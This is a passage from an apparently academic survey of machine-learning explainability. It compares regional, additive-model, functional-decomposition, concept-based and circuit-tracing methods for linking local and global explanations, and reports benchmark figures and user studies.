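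They tried the tool on a neural network that accepted or rejected 6,600 credit applicants. One group's results depended mainly on recent credit enquiries and late payments, and another's on the age of the applicants' accounts. Another group had no large attributions, and the expert removed it as noise. Removing it makes the overall picture clearer, but the model still made decisions about those applicants, and they may be the ones who most need a better explanation.

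In another test, the expert added meaningless features to the data. These features tended to receive larger attributions for applicants without a clear reason for their result.

Grouping by attributions alone can put very different people together because their explanations happen to match. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets several requirements for groups. There should be few of them, each should occupy its own region of the input space, and its members' explanations should be close to the group's average. The group's explanation should depend only on how the model behaves inside the group, and both the groups and their explanations should be stable.

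These requirements make the groups and the explanations depend on each other. CohEx starts with randomly chosen cases as centres and assigns every other case to the nearest one. It recalculates each group's explanations using only that group's members, then adds or removes centres to make the explanations within groups more alike. It repeats these steps until the result stops improving, and restarts the whole process several times.

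Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with other methods on bike data, using four groups for each method. To test whether a group's explanation depended on the model's behaviour elsewhere, they made the model partly random outside the group and measured how much the explanation changed.

| Method | Disagreement within groups | Change caused by outside behaviour | Agreement between repeated runs | Separate regions |
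|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | no |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | yes |
| Clustering without recalculation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | yes |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | yes |

Recalculation clearly makes the explanations depend less on other cases. The comparison in the first column is less fair, because CohEx changes the explanations its score depends on. Meng and colleagues also replaced REPID's ICE curves with Shapley values, so the REPID row doesn't show results for the original method.

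CohEx's main weakness is that its groups change from run to run. REPID scored perfectly on consistency, mostly because its search has no random step. When Meng and colleagues used LIME, which samples at random, REPID's agreement between runs fell to 47 percent on another dataset.

### Whether the groups hold up

Repeated runs on the same data don't show whether a new sample would produce similar groups. The GADGET paper has better evidence, because Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulations 30 times with fresh data and newly trained models. In the simulation with five true groups, every version of the method chose the right feature for the first split in all 30 repetitions. The later splits varied more. For one model, the version based on ICE curves produced between two and seven groups, and another version produced between three and 15. An analyst should trust the first split more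 than the later ones.

When features are strongly correlated, even the first split can be wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, the ICE version chose the wrong feature for a neural network in 30 percent of repetitions, because ICE curves include combinations of values that rarely occur. A version based on accumulated local effects, which measure the effect of small changes in a feature only among cases that already have similar values of it, chose the right feature every time. With real data, an analyst can resample the rows, retrain the model and check whether the same rule appears again.

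A good rule also has to be easy for the reader to understand. "Working days" is, and so are the groups that GADGET found in a model imitating COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. GADGET split 3,373 defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. On average, predicted risk differed only slightly by ethnicity and gender, but the differences were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. A reviewer could investigate those two groups.

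A CohEx group consists of all cases closer to its centre than to any other group's, which is precise but hard to put into words. SUBPLEX groups are easier to name, for example by late payments, but such a name describes why the model made its predictions and doesn't identify the people in the group. Even a clear rule can include the wrong feature if that feature is only correlated with the one the model uses.

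The number of curves can also grow quickly. Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to a spam filter with 57 features. After selecting 12 that interacted, they found five groups and removed 67 percent of the disagreement. They describe this as reducing the number of plots from 57 to 12, but 12 features in five groups make 60 curves. None of these papers measures how many curves a person can read. Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists for an hour each but didn't test their understanding. The map of dots puzzled some of them, and one called it "quite abstract".

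Meng and colleagues present local and global explanations as two ends of a scale, with one group per case at the local end and a single group of all cases at the global end. The loan example shows a problem with using groups in place of both. Applicants with a missed payment score 35 on average. Compared with this group, the applicant who scores 40 gets +5 for steady income and 0 for the missed payment, because everyone in the group has one. The explanation therefore leaves out the reason for the refusal. In a group of one, every Shapley value would be zero.

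A refused applicant therefore still needs a comparison with people outside the group. An analyst can replace a misleading global curve with a few regional ones, as with the hour of the day in the bike data. Where the curves already agree, splitting them only gives the analyst more to read.

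## Models and formulas that give both readings at once

Averaging, merging and grouping all build more general explanations from explanations of single predictions. The alternative is to start with one model or formula that a person can read for one case or for all cases.

The loan formula gives both readings. Applicants with the same payment record get the same attribution for it, and the same is true of income. The average score and the two possible attributions for each feature therefore explain the whole model, and an applicant's own attributions, one for each feature, explain her score exactly.

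### Additive models

A generalized additive model keeps this structure but replaces the fixed weights with curves:

y = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here b₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one feature. In a credit model, the curve for income might rise steeply up to €30,000 and then level off. The curves make up the entire model, so they are a global explanation in the structural sense. To explain one applicant's prediction, an analyst reads the height of each curve at that applicant's value. These heights and the constant add up exactly to the prediction.

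The same curves can also be used to rank features by importance. One common measure of importance is a curve's average distance from its own mean over all cases (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*).

An additive model has no interactions, so moving from one income to another changes the sum by the same amount for every applicant. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, the sum is usually in log-odds, which the model then converts to a probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises one of 90 percent only to 96 percent. The same height on a curve can therefore have different effects on two applicants' probabilities of approval.

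Hastie and Tibshirani's original additive models used smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine, which Harsha Nori and colleagues released in 2019, builds its curves from small decision trees, so they can also follow sudden jumps. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies the method to ground movement, describes the training roughly as follows:

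1. Start with a constant, so that every case gets the same prediction.
2. Fit a small tree that uses only one feature to the remaining errors, and add a small fraction of its output to the model.
3. Recalculate the errors, do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through the features.
4. Add terms for selected pairs of features, fitted to the errors that are left.
5. Shift each term so that its average is zero, and move the difference into the constant.

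The fraction in step 2 has to be small because otherwise, when two features carry similar information, whichever came first would get most of the credit. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that with small steps the order of the features has little influence on the final model.

A pair term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a surface, which software can draw as a coloured map. A model with 60 features has 1,770 possible pairs, too many to read. A procedure called FAST therefore starts with the finished curves and adds pairs one at a time, choosing those that most reduce the remaining error. The local explanation then includes the heights of both the curves and the surfaces.

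Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these surfaces are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a single smooth hump and reports that, on six datasets, the resulting model's accuracy is similar to that of additive models without pairs and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs.

Even a readable curve may make no sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) therefore proposes training the full model first and then letting an expert remove or add terms, which lowers accuracy somewhat. The expert can do this because each term is a separate part of the model.

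### Rewriting any model as a sum

An analyst can also put a black box into this form after training. Any model m can be written as a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on, up to a term that involves every feature:

m(x) = m₀ + Σ mⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Statisticians call this a functional decomposition. Without a further condition, a model has many decompositions. For example, the model f = x₁ · x₂ from the earlier comparison can be written as a single pair term or as x₁ + (x₁ · x₂ − x₁). The second form makes x₁ appear to have an effect of its own.

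Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, propose a condition that leaves only one possibility. Choose any set of features S and average over their values in the data while holding the other features fixed. The terms that contain at least one feature from S must then add up to zero. In symbols, for every S,

Σ ∫ m_T(x_T) p_S(x_S) dx_S = 0,

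where the sum covers every term T that shares a feature with S, and p_S is the distribution of the features in S. In other words, averaging over a feature must have the same effect as deleting every term that contains it. The second way of writing f fails this test, because averaging over x₂ turns its pair term into −x₁.

For a model with two features, the condition gives:

- m₀ = the average prediction;
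- m₁(x₁) = the average prediction with x₁ fixed, minus m₀;
- m₂(x₂) = the average prediction with x₂ fixed, minus m₀;
- m₁₂(x₁, x₂) = whatever remains of the prediction.

The partial dependence plot for feature k averages over all the other features, which removes every term that contains any of them and leaves only m₀ + mₖ(xₖ).

Shapley values take one more step. Because SHAP averages over the features it has not yet revealed, a term has no effect until all of its features are known, and the last of them to appear gets the whole term as credit. Over all orders, each feature in a pair comes last half the time, and each feature in a group of three comes last a third of the time. The Shapley value of feature k is therefore

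φₖ = mₖ + ½ (all pair terms containing k) + ⅓ (all three-feature terms containing k) + …

This holds for the common version of SHAP.

The decomposition shows why f and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 had the same local explanation for the case (1, 1):

| Value at (1, 1) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Term for x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| Term for x₂ | 0 | ½ |
| Pair term | 1 | 0 |
| Partial dependence for x₁ | 0 | ½ |
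| Shapley value of x₁ | 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ | ½ + ½ · 0 = ½ |

The ½ is x₁'s own effect under g, but under f it is half of an effect that the two features have only in combination, so changing x₁ alone reverses that effect.

A Shapley value can also be zero because a feature's own effect and its interactions cancel out. Hiabu and colleagues consider the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the term for x₁ is +0.4 and the pair term is −0.8. The Shapley value for x₁ is its own term plus half the pair term, which is 0. An analyst who reports the two terms separately won't conclude that x₁ has no effect on this prediction.

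Separate terms also let an analyst remove a feature from a trained model. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Pay was one unit per hour, plus 20 units for being male. A model trained on sex and hours predicted a median pay gap of 29.79 units. Retraining without sex left the gap unchanged, because hours were correlated with sex. Deleting every term that contained sex reduced the gap to 10.57 units, close to the 10 units due to hours. The method assumes that sex influences hours and not the reverse, and it doesn't determine whether the remaining gap is fair.

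### How the explanations fit together

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the common version of SHAP recovers an additive model's curves exactly, even when the features are correlated. When they checked this on an additive model of travel data, the estimated Shapley values for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's curve.

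They also define a series of explanations that runs from the ordinary Shapley value to the full decomposition. The second explanation in the series gives pairs of features their own attributions, and the third adds groups of three.

LIME and Shapley values are local in different senses, which are often confused. LIME describes how a model behaves near a case, while a Shapley value depends on the case's own feature values and on averages over the data. A Shapley value therefore doesn't specifically show how a small change to the case's features would affect the prediction.

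*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) places more methods in the same scheme. A feature's pure effect is the term for that feature alone. Its partial effect, the Shapley value, adds a share of each interaction that involves the feature, and its full effect adds all of each such interaction. For x₁ in the case (1, 1), these effects are 0, ½ and 1 under f, but all three are ½ under g. Partial dependence plots show pure effects and permutation importance measures full effects, which is one reason the two can rank the same features differently.

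Each effect has one local version and two global versions. The local version uses the terms' values for one case. One global version measures how much the terms make predictions vary, and the other measures how much they reduce the model's errors. In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variation in predictions but a strong full effect, because it interacted with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure effects would have underestimated income's influence.

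Recent work uses these connections to produce global and local explanations from one calculation. The network in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) is built from functional ANOVA terms, so its functions are the global explanation and their values for one case are the local one. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) estimates the terms of an existing model, after which each further explanation takes little computation. *GRANITE* (2026) builds on Fumagalli and colleagues' framework to look for regions where different explanations agree.

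### The number of terms

A full decomposition of a model with 10 features has 1,024 terms, and one with 20 features has over a million. Many of these terms may be zero. For example, a model that adds up trees using at most three features each has no interactions among four or more features. The software by Hiabu and colleagues uses this fact to calculate the terms exactly.

Other models do not give both readings so easily. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among many features at once, and such interactions are hard to estimate. In tests with a checkerboard pattern, they could measure an interaction among three features precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect an interaction among seven, but measuring it precisely would have required an impractical number of samples.

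Limiting a model to interactions between pairs of features keeps the explanation short but may leave out important larger interactions. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) compares the explainable boosting machine with MJBoost, which allows larger interactions. On artificial data where 88 percent of the variation came from interactions among three features, the explainable boosting machine's error was 0.98, about as bad as always guessing the average, while MJBoost's was 0.09.

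The differences on real data were mostly smaller. MJBoost's error was 3.5 percent lower on Californian house prices and no lower on the strength of concrete, but it was 32 percent lower on aircraft wing noise. An analyst therefore can't assume that pairs are enough, but can check by comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of model.

### Correlated features

The common version of SHAP fills in hidden features with values from all cases, which can create combinations that never occur. Using only cases that match the known features avoids this, but it changes the decomposition and can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

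Suppose a lender's score is 50 + 10a, where a is 1 for applicants with steady income and 0 for the rest. Half of the applicants have steady income, and the same half have savings. Someone with both scores 60, which is 5 above average. If the analyst fills in hidden features from all applicants, income gets +5 and savings get 0. If the analyst uses only applicants who match the features already revealed, revealing either feature also reveals the other. Whichever is revealed first gets the full +5, so averaging over both orders gives each feature +2.5. Using all applicants shows what the formula uses, while using only matching applicants shows which facts about an applicant help predict the score.

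Fumagalli and colleagues simulated a milder version with four features and a correlation of 0.9. When they used only matching cases, the three features that mattered and the one that didn't all had equally large pure effects. They recommend that analysts choose the reference based on how much the explanation should reflect the relationships among features. Correlation can also cause errors in the software. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) shows that a shortcut for computing SHAP in tree models gives the wrong values at a correlation of only 0.3, and that more data doesn't correct them.

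Additive models avoid the problem of filling in hidden features, because anyone can read their curves directly. But correlation between features affects which curves training produces. Suppose a lender accidentally records the same debt figure in two columns, x₁ and x₂. For any applicant, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ then give the same prediction. A model trained without the second column would have a slope of 2 for x₁, and adding the column could change that slope to 1 or 5. For an applicant whose debt figure is 1, the two columns would contribute 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, depending on the model.

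The effect also occurs when features are related but not identical. Zhang and colleagues trained additive neural networks on artificial data in which one feature was roughly the square of another. The error was 0.528 using one of these features and 0.539 using the other instead, a difference too small to show which curve was right.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) penalise correlation between the curves' outputs during training. This reduces contributions that cancel each other out, and they report little loss of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tried this penalty on two features with a correlation of 0.9, the outputs became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

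Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training algorithms could produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves. Models that relied on only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. They considered tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy overall.

The curves in all of these cases correctly describe how their own model makes predictions, but they are less reliable as evidence about the world or about what another equally good model would do. A lender that picks one of several equally accurate models therefore also chooses which reasons its applicants will receive.

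### Whether to avoid black boxes

If a readable model gives exact explanations of both kinds, it may seem unnecessary to explain black boxes. The best-known advocate of this view is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She says developers should instead design interpretable models from the start.

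In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and a co-author write that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting, where an occasional mistake matters little. For decisions where even one mistake could be too many, they recommend always aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box. They doubt that such decisions ever require a black box, and say that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

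The argument is strongest for models with many interactions, because short explanations distort them. If a black box is nearly additive, its Shapley values already show how the prediction changes with each feature, so the choice makes less difference to what a person can learn.

The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate, in which case more people get a wrong decision. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check this with a continually updated comparison of methods on 51 datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets. A second measure, improvability, is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's on each dataset, averaged over all datasets.

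Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings at the end of October 2026, which include:

| Method | Readable | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | no | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | no | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | no | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | yes | 949 | 34.6% |

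The boosting machine does much better than a linear model and somewhat better than a random forest. Going by the ratings, XGBoost should beat it on about two datasets in three, but with default settings the two score nearly the same, at 1,209 and 1,192. The boosting machine is weaker at predicting numbers. On the 13 datasets with that task, its tuned version scores 1,105, behind the random forest at 1,130 and XGBoost at 1,422.

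The larger gap is with foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular. Developers train these neural networks in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, and the networks then make predictions for a new table from its labelled examples without further training. Because of them, choosing a readable model now means giving up more accuracy. In June 2025, the best method's error was on average 14.4 percent lower than that of the boosting machine's strongest version, and by October 2026 it was 20.6 percent lower. Part of the increase in this gap arises because the best method on each dataset is now chosen from a larger set.

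On average, readable models no longer match the best black boxes on tabular data. But that average covers 51 datasets, and the gap may be different for a particular lender or hospital, which can train both kinds of model and measure it. It should also try more than one readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

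Benchmark scores also leave out the errors that an expert could find by reading the curves and correct before anyone uses the model. These comparisons can show how much less accurate a readable model is, but none of them measures how often experts find and correct such errors.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which interactions an additive model should include. With four interactions selected this way, an explainable boosting machine was more accurate than XGBoost on the datasets tested. The foundation model is needed only during development, and the people who check or receive the predictions can read the additive model.

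## Image and language models

Averaging a feature's effect over many cases works for income but not for a pixel, because the same pixel shows something different in each photograph. A local explanation of an image classifier is often a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. Averaging the heatmaps of 100 zebra photographs would produce a blur, brightest where photographers tend to place the animal, and wouldn't show whether the model relies on stripes, legs or savannah. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps instead, but a person still has to work out what the model relies on.

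Words are easier to compare across inputs than parts of images are. "Boring" is the same word in every review, so van der Linden and colleagues could rank words across documents. But "funny" counts for a film in one review and against it in another that says "not funny". Reviewers can also express the same opinion in entirely different words.

Researchers usually respond by looking for a shared vocabulary. It can be made up of concepts people name in advance, such as stripes, or patterns the network detects, which this section calls internal features. An analyst can score either kind on one input, then average or count the scores across many inputs.

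### Scoring a concept on one image and on many

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) combined a local method with a global one in *Best of both worlds*. The local method, integrated gradients, gradually turns an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, into the real image, adding up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way.

The global method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). It uses a network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes from an image, and treats them as a point in space. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst takes these steps:

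1. Collect some pictures of stripes and some without, and record their activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, represents stripes.
3. For each zebra photograph, check whether a small step along v raises the network's zebra output.
4. Report the share of photographs for which it does.

The last step ignores the size of the effect. Stripes that could raise the output from 0.90 to 0.92 count as much as stripes that could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9.

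Schrouff and colleagues replaced steps 3 and 4 with a score they call integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). If a is the image's activations and a′ the baseline's, then

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average slope of the output along v between a′ and a)

The bracket measures how far the image differs from the baseline in the direction of the concept, and the slope measures how much the output changes along that direction. The score for one photograph is a local explanation, and the average score over all zebra photographs is a global explanation in the same units, so an analyst can see whether stripes mattered more in this photograph than usual. In some hand-picked examples, the score for stripes rose and the score for "horse" fell as the camera zoomed in on a zebra.

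The formula becomes simpler at the last layer of a yes-or-no model, if the baseline is a point where the model is undecided:

ICS = c² × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the predicted probability, and c is the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and the direction the model uses. Suppose a model that recognises vertical bars gives a picture of one a probability of 0.98. The "vertical" direction matches the model's own, so c = 1 and the ICS is 0.48. The "red" direction should have c = 0, but the analyst estimates it from a limited set of pictures and gets c = 0.1, so its ICS is only 0.005. TCAV gives both concepts the maximum score of 1, because a small step in either direction raises the output for every image. If the analyst repeated the estimate and got c = −0.1, the TCAV score for "red" would drop to 0, but its ICS would still be 0.005.

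The same thing happened in tests where Schrouff and colleagues knew the right answer. They trained a network to tell vertical from horizontal bars, which were red or green at random. The network classified every test image correctly, so it can't have relied on colour, but TCAV found colour significant in two of the three layers. ICS scored colour near 0, and orientation near 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. In a second test, with objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, TCAV typically gave irrelevant concepts a score of either 0 or 1, while ICS again scored them near 0.

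TCAV and ICS can lead to different conclusions about bias. For the class "basketball" in a public image dataset, TCAV gave perceived race a score of 0.91 and perceived gender 0.85, but their ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of random directions. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model unbiased. ICS depends on the baseline and needs many example pictures. With few pictures relative to the number of activations, the measured difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45 to 15 percentage points.

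### Guessing what the model will answer

In the paper's user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a classifier's top answer for each of 40 pictures would be "zebra". All received basic facts about the model, such as its accuracy. Agreement between participants is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Explanations shown | Participants | Correct guesses | Agreement |
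|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Global | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

Global explanations alone didn't help, but the task was a poor test of them because every question was about a single picture and many of the pictures were unusual.

The improvement with both kinds of explanation is large, but no group saw only local explanations, so the study can't show whether the global ones contributed to it. Some participants reported using the global explanations to decide how much weight to give each local score.

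The local scores may also have revealed the model's answer. ICS measures how much a concept contributed to the rise in the zebra output, so a picture that the model doesn't classify as a zebra tends to score near zero on every concept, as a cross between a donkey and a zebra did. A participant could guess correctly from such scores without learning how the model uses stripes. On the 11 pictures that the model misclassified, people with both explanations were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

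### Concepts from inside the network

Participants also wondered whether the list of concepts was complete. If a model relies on a concept that isn't on the list, every listed concept can score near zero.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that starts from concepts the network itself has learned. An older method passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers to the pixels. Concept relevance propagation follows only the part of the score that passes through a chosen internal unit, so each unit gets its own heatmap. The heatmap shows where in the image the unit responded, and other images that activate the same unit help a person see what it detects. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) applies the same restriction to concepts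 that people define, using vectors like TCAV's.

A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, however. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, therefore use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the activations at each place in the image as a mixture of a few of them. Their dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active in one place. The later layers receive only this rewritten version, so the concepts are part of the calculation and not an interpretation added afterwards. The network also uses special layers whose output, for any given image, is a weighted sum of their inputs. Two sums are therefore exact:

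- the score for a class is the sum of the concepts' contributions;
- the activation of a concept is the sum of the pixels' contributions.

In one photograph, for example, the concept "yellow" supplies 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus".

This resembles an additive model, except that the weights in the sums change from image to image, so no fixed curve shows how much "yellow" contributes. The local explanation is exact, but a global one still requires averaging over many images, which can hide interactions, as it does with Shapley values.

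Because all classes share the dictionary, the concepts can explain confusions between classes. FaCT misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, and heatmaps for the two classes didn't show why. The concepts explained the error, because those for a ball, jerseys, shirts and bare limbs had contributed to both scores. Naming the concepts is less exact than adding up their contributions. For example, when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used software to label the concepts, the best label it produced for the limbs was "flexible".

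The design lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by less than three percentage points. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order given by earlier importance measures, so the contributions identify what the network uses. The dictionary scored 0.37 on consistency, which measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images, while the network's own units scored 0.09.

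In a study with 38 volunteers, people found the concepts much easier to interpret than the units. Showing which pixels had activated a concept raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point out of five. Some of that increase may have another cause, because the published comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without this help, and concepts with low scores tend to score higher with a second group of raters even without help. The volunteers judged single concepts, so the study doesn't show whether they understood the model's decisions.

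### Tracing one response from a language model

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models look for circuits, connected parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. Calderon and Reichart classify this research as global, and much of it does average over many prompts to find one circuit for a task. *Query Circuits* points out that such a circuit explains a general ability but not why the model answered a particular question as it did.

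Attribution graphs, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, explain a single response. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to make one:

1. Train a replacement for some of the model's layers, built from millions of internal features of which only a few hundred are active at once. People can label many of them by reading the texts that activate them.
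2. Run the prompt. Add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original, and fix the attention patterns, which control how the model moves information between words. The outputs now match exactly.
3. Draw each active feature as a node. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first one's activity times the weight between them.
4. Remove the nodes that hardly affect the response, and group the rest by meaning.
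5. Suppress or activate some groups in the original model to check that the response changes as the graph predicts.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

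Step 2 makes the graph local because the error terms and attention patterns are specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to an approximation that is accurate at one point but less accurate farther away, like the tangent to x². They want circuits whose links hold for every prompt, and say their work falls short because it offers "only a locally valid attribution graph".

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In about half of the poems they examined, they found signs that the model had planned a rhyme. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned one or the method had missed the plan.

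### From one prompt to many

The replacement model also has weights between internal features that are the same for every prompt, which might seem to provide the global account. But two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, and such a weight has no effect on anything the model writes. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

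adjusted weight = weight × (average of source activity × target activity) / (average target activity)

The correction changes a weight of 5 to 0 if the two features never occur together. This deletes a real connection when one feature always prevents the other from activating. The weights also leave out everything that passes through attention. They worked well for adding two numbers below 100, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed a feature for answers ending in 5. The researchers mostly found them hard to understand elsewhere.

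Comparing graphs from different prompts is also difficult, because features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Counting the features two graphs share can therefore miss a mechanism they have in common.

Researchers in 2026 have used several methods to move from explaining single prompts to more general explanations. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". They wrote 3,000 of these, using 15 wordings and two orders of the names, then traced a circuit for each one that a model completed correctly. Their method doesn't need a replacement model, and it explains the attention patterns that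 Anthropic's graphs hold fixed.

None of the three models used just one circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small the circuits fell into two families by the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording. Franco and colleagues represent each family by the circuit most similar to the others in it, which amounts to a regional explanation. This works less well for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, because its circuits for the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits chosen from the whole set.

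*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found more overlap. It traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs shared a core of features that appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, but differed outside that core. Some of this gap in frequency is to be expected, because the core consists of the features that best predicted how strongly the model represented the concept, and a feature that rarely appears can't predict much.

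*Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps one fact fixed and varies the phrasing. It discards internal features that move in opposite directions under different phrasings, then combines each remaining feature's scores in two ways. Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and feature B scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. The "breadth" formula averages the square roots and squares the result, which gives 1 for A and 0.25 for B. The "peak" formula averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives 1 for A and 2 for B. As with rankings of words, the summary depends on the formula, but here the analyst can choose whether to favor features that recur across phrasings or features that matter greatly in one.

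These comparisons all need many graphs, and labelling one by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group and label the features for 5 to 60 cents a graph. They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, using graphs from Gemma-2-2B. The language model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 graphs, and a manual check found the relevant features in two more. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely. This is much better evidence for a general two-step mechanism than one graph, though only for one kind of question and one small model.

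Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another model pick 10 for people to read. Two of those 10 proved interesting. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found.

### Showing the analyses to students

Most of these graphs are for specialists. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application for a wider audience and tested it with 18 computer science undergraduates. One page shows a heatmap of the words in a prompt, and another shows a circuit graph for the same prompt. A third gives wider context by placing the prompt on a map of 120 kinds of task, such as translating into German or naming a capital. An AI model writes an explanation of each chart, and the software checks the explanation's statements against the underlying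 data. Between 87 and 92 percent of the statements about heatmaps passed, and 96 to 98 percent of those about circuits did, although the model that wrote the explanations also did some of the checking.

The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95 percent right, intermediate users 98 percent and experts 100 percent. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score, and suggest that the system lowered barriers for beginners. But the high scores may only mean that the questions were easy, and no group worked without the AI explanations. The students often relied on the person running the session for context.

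The map of tasks was popular with the students, and its clarity got the highest possible median rating. Many students found the full circuit graph overwhelming, even though it covered only one prompt, and they preferred a view that let them explore a small part of it at a time.

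## What people understand from one kind or both

People can misunderstand a model even after reading a correct explanation of it. Researchers measure understanding in two ways. Felt understanding is how well people think they understand a model, which they usually report on a rating scale. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions with right answers, such as what the model will predict for a new case.

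The case for offering both local and global explanations is stronger if people who see only local ones infer false general rules from them, and if people who see both kinds understand more than people who see one.

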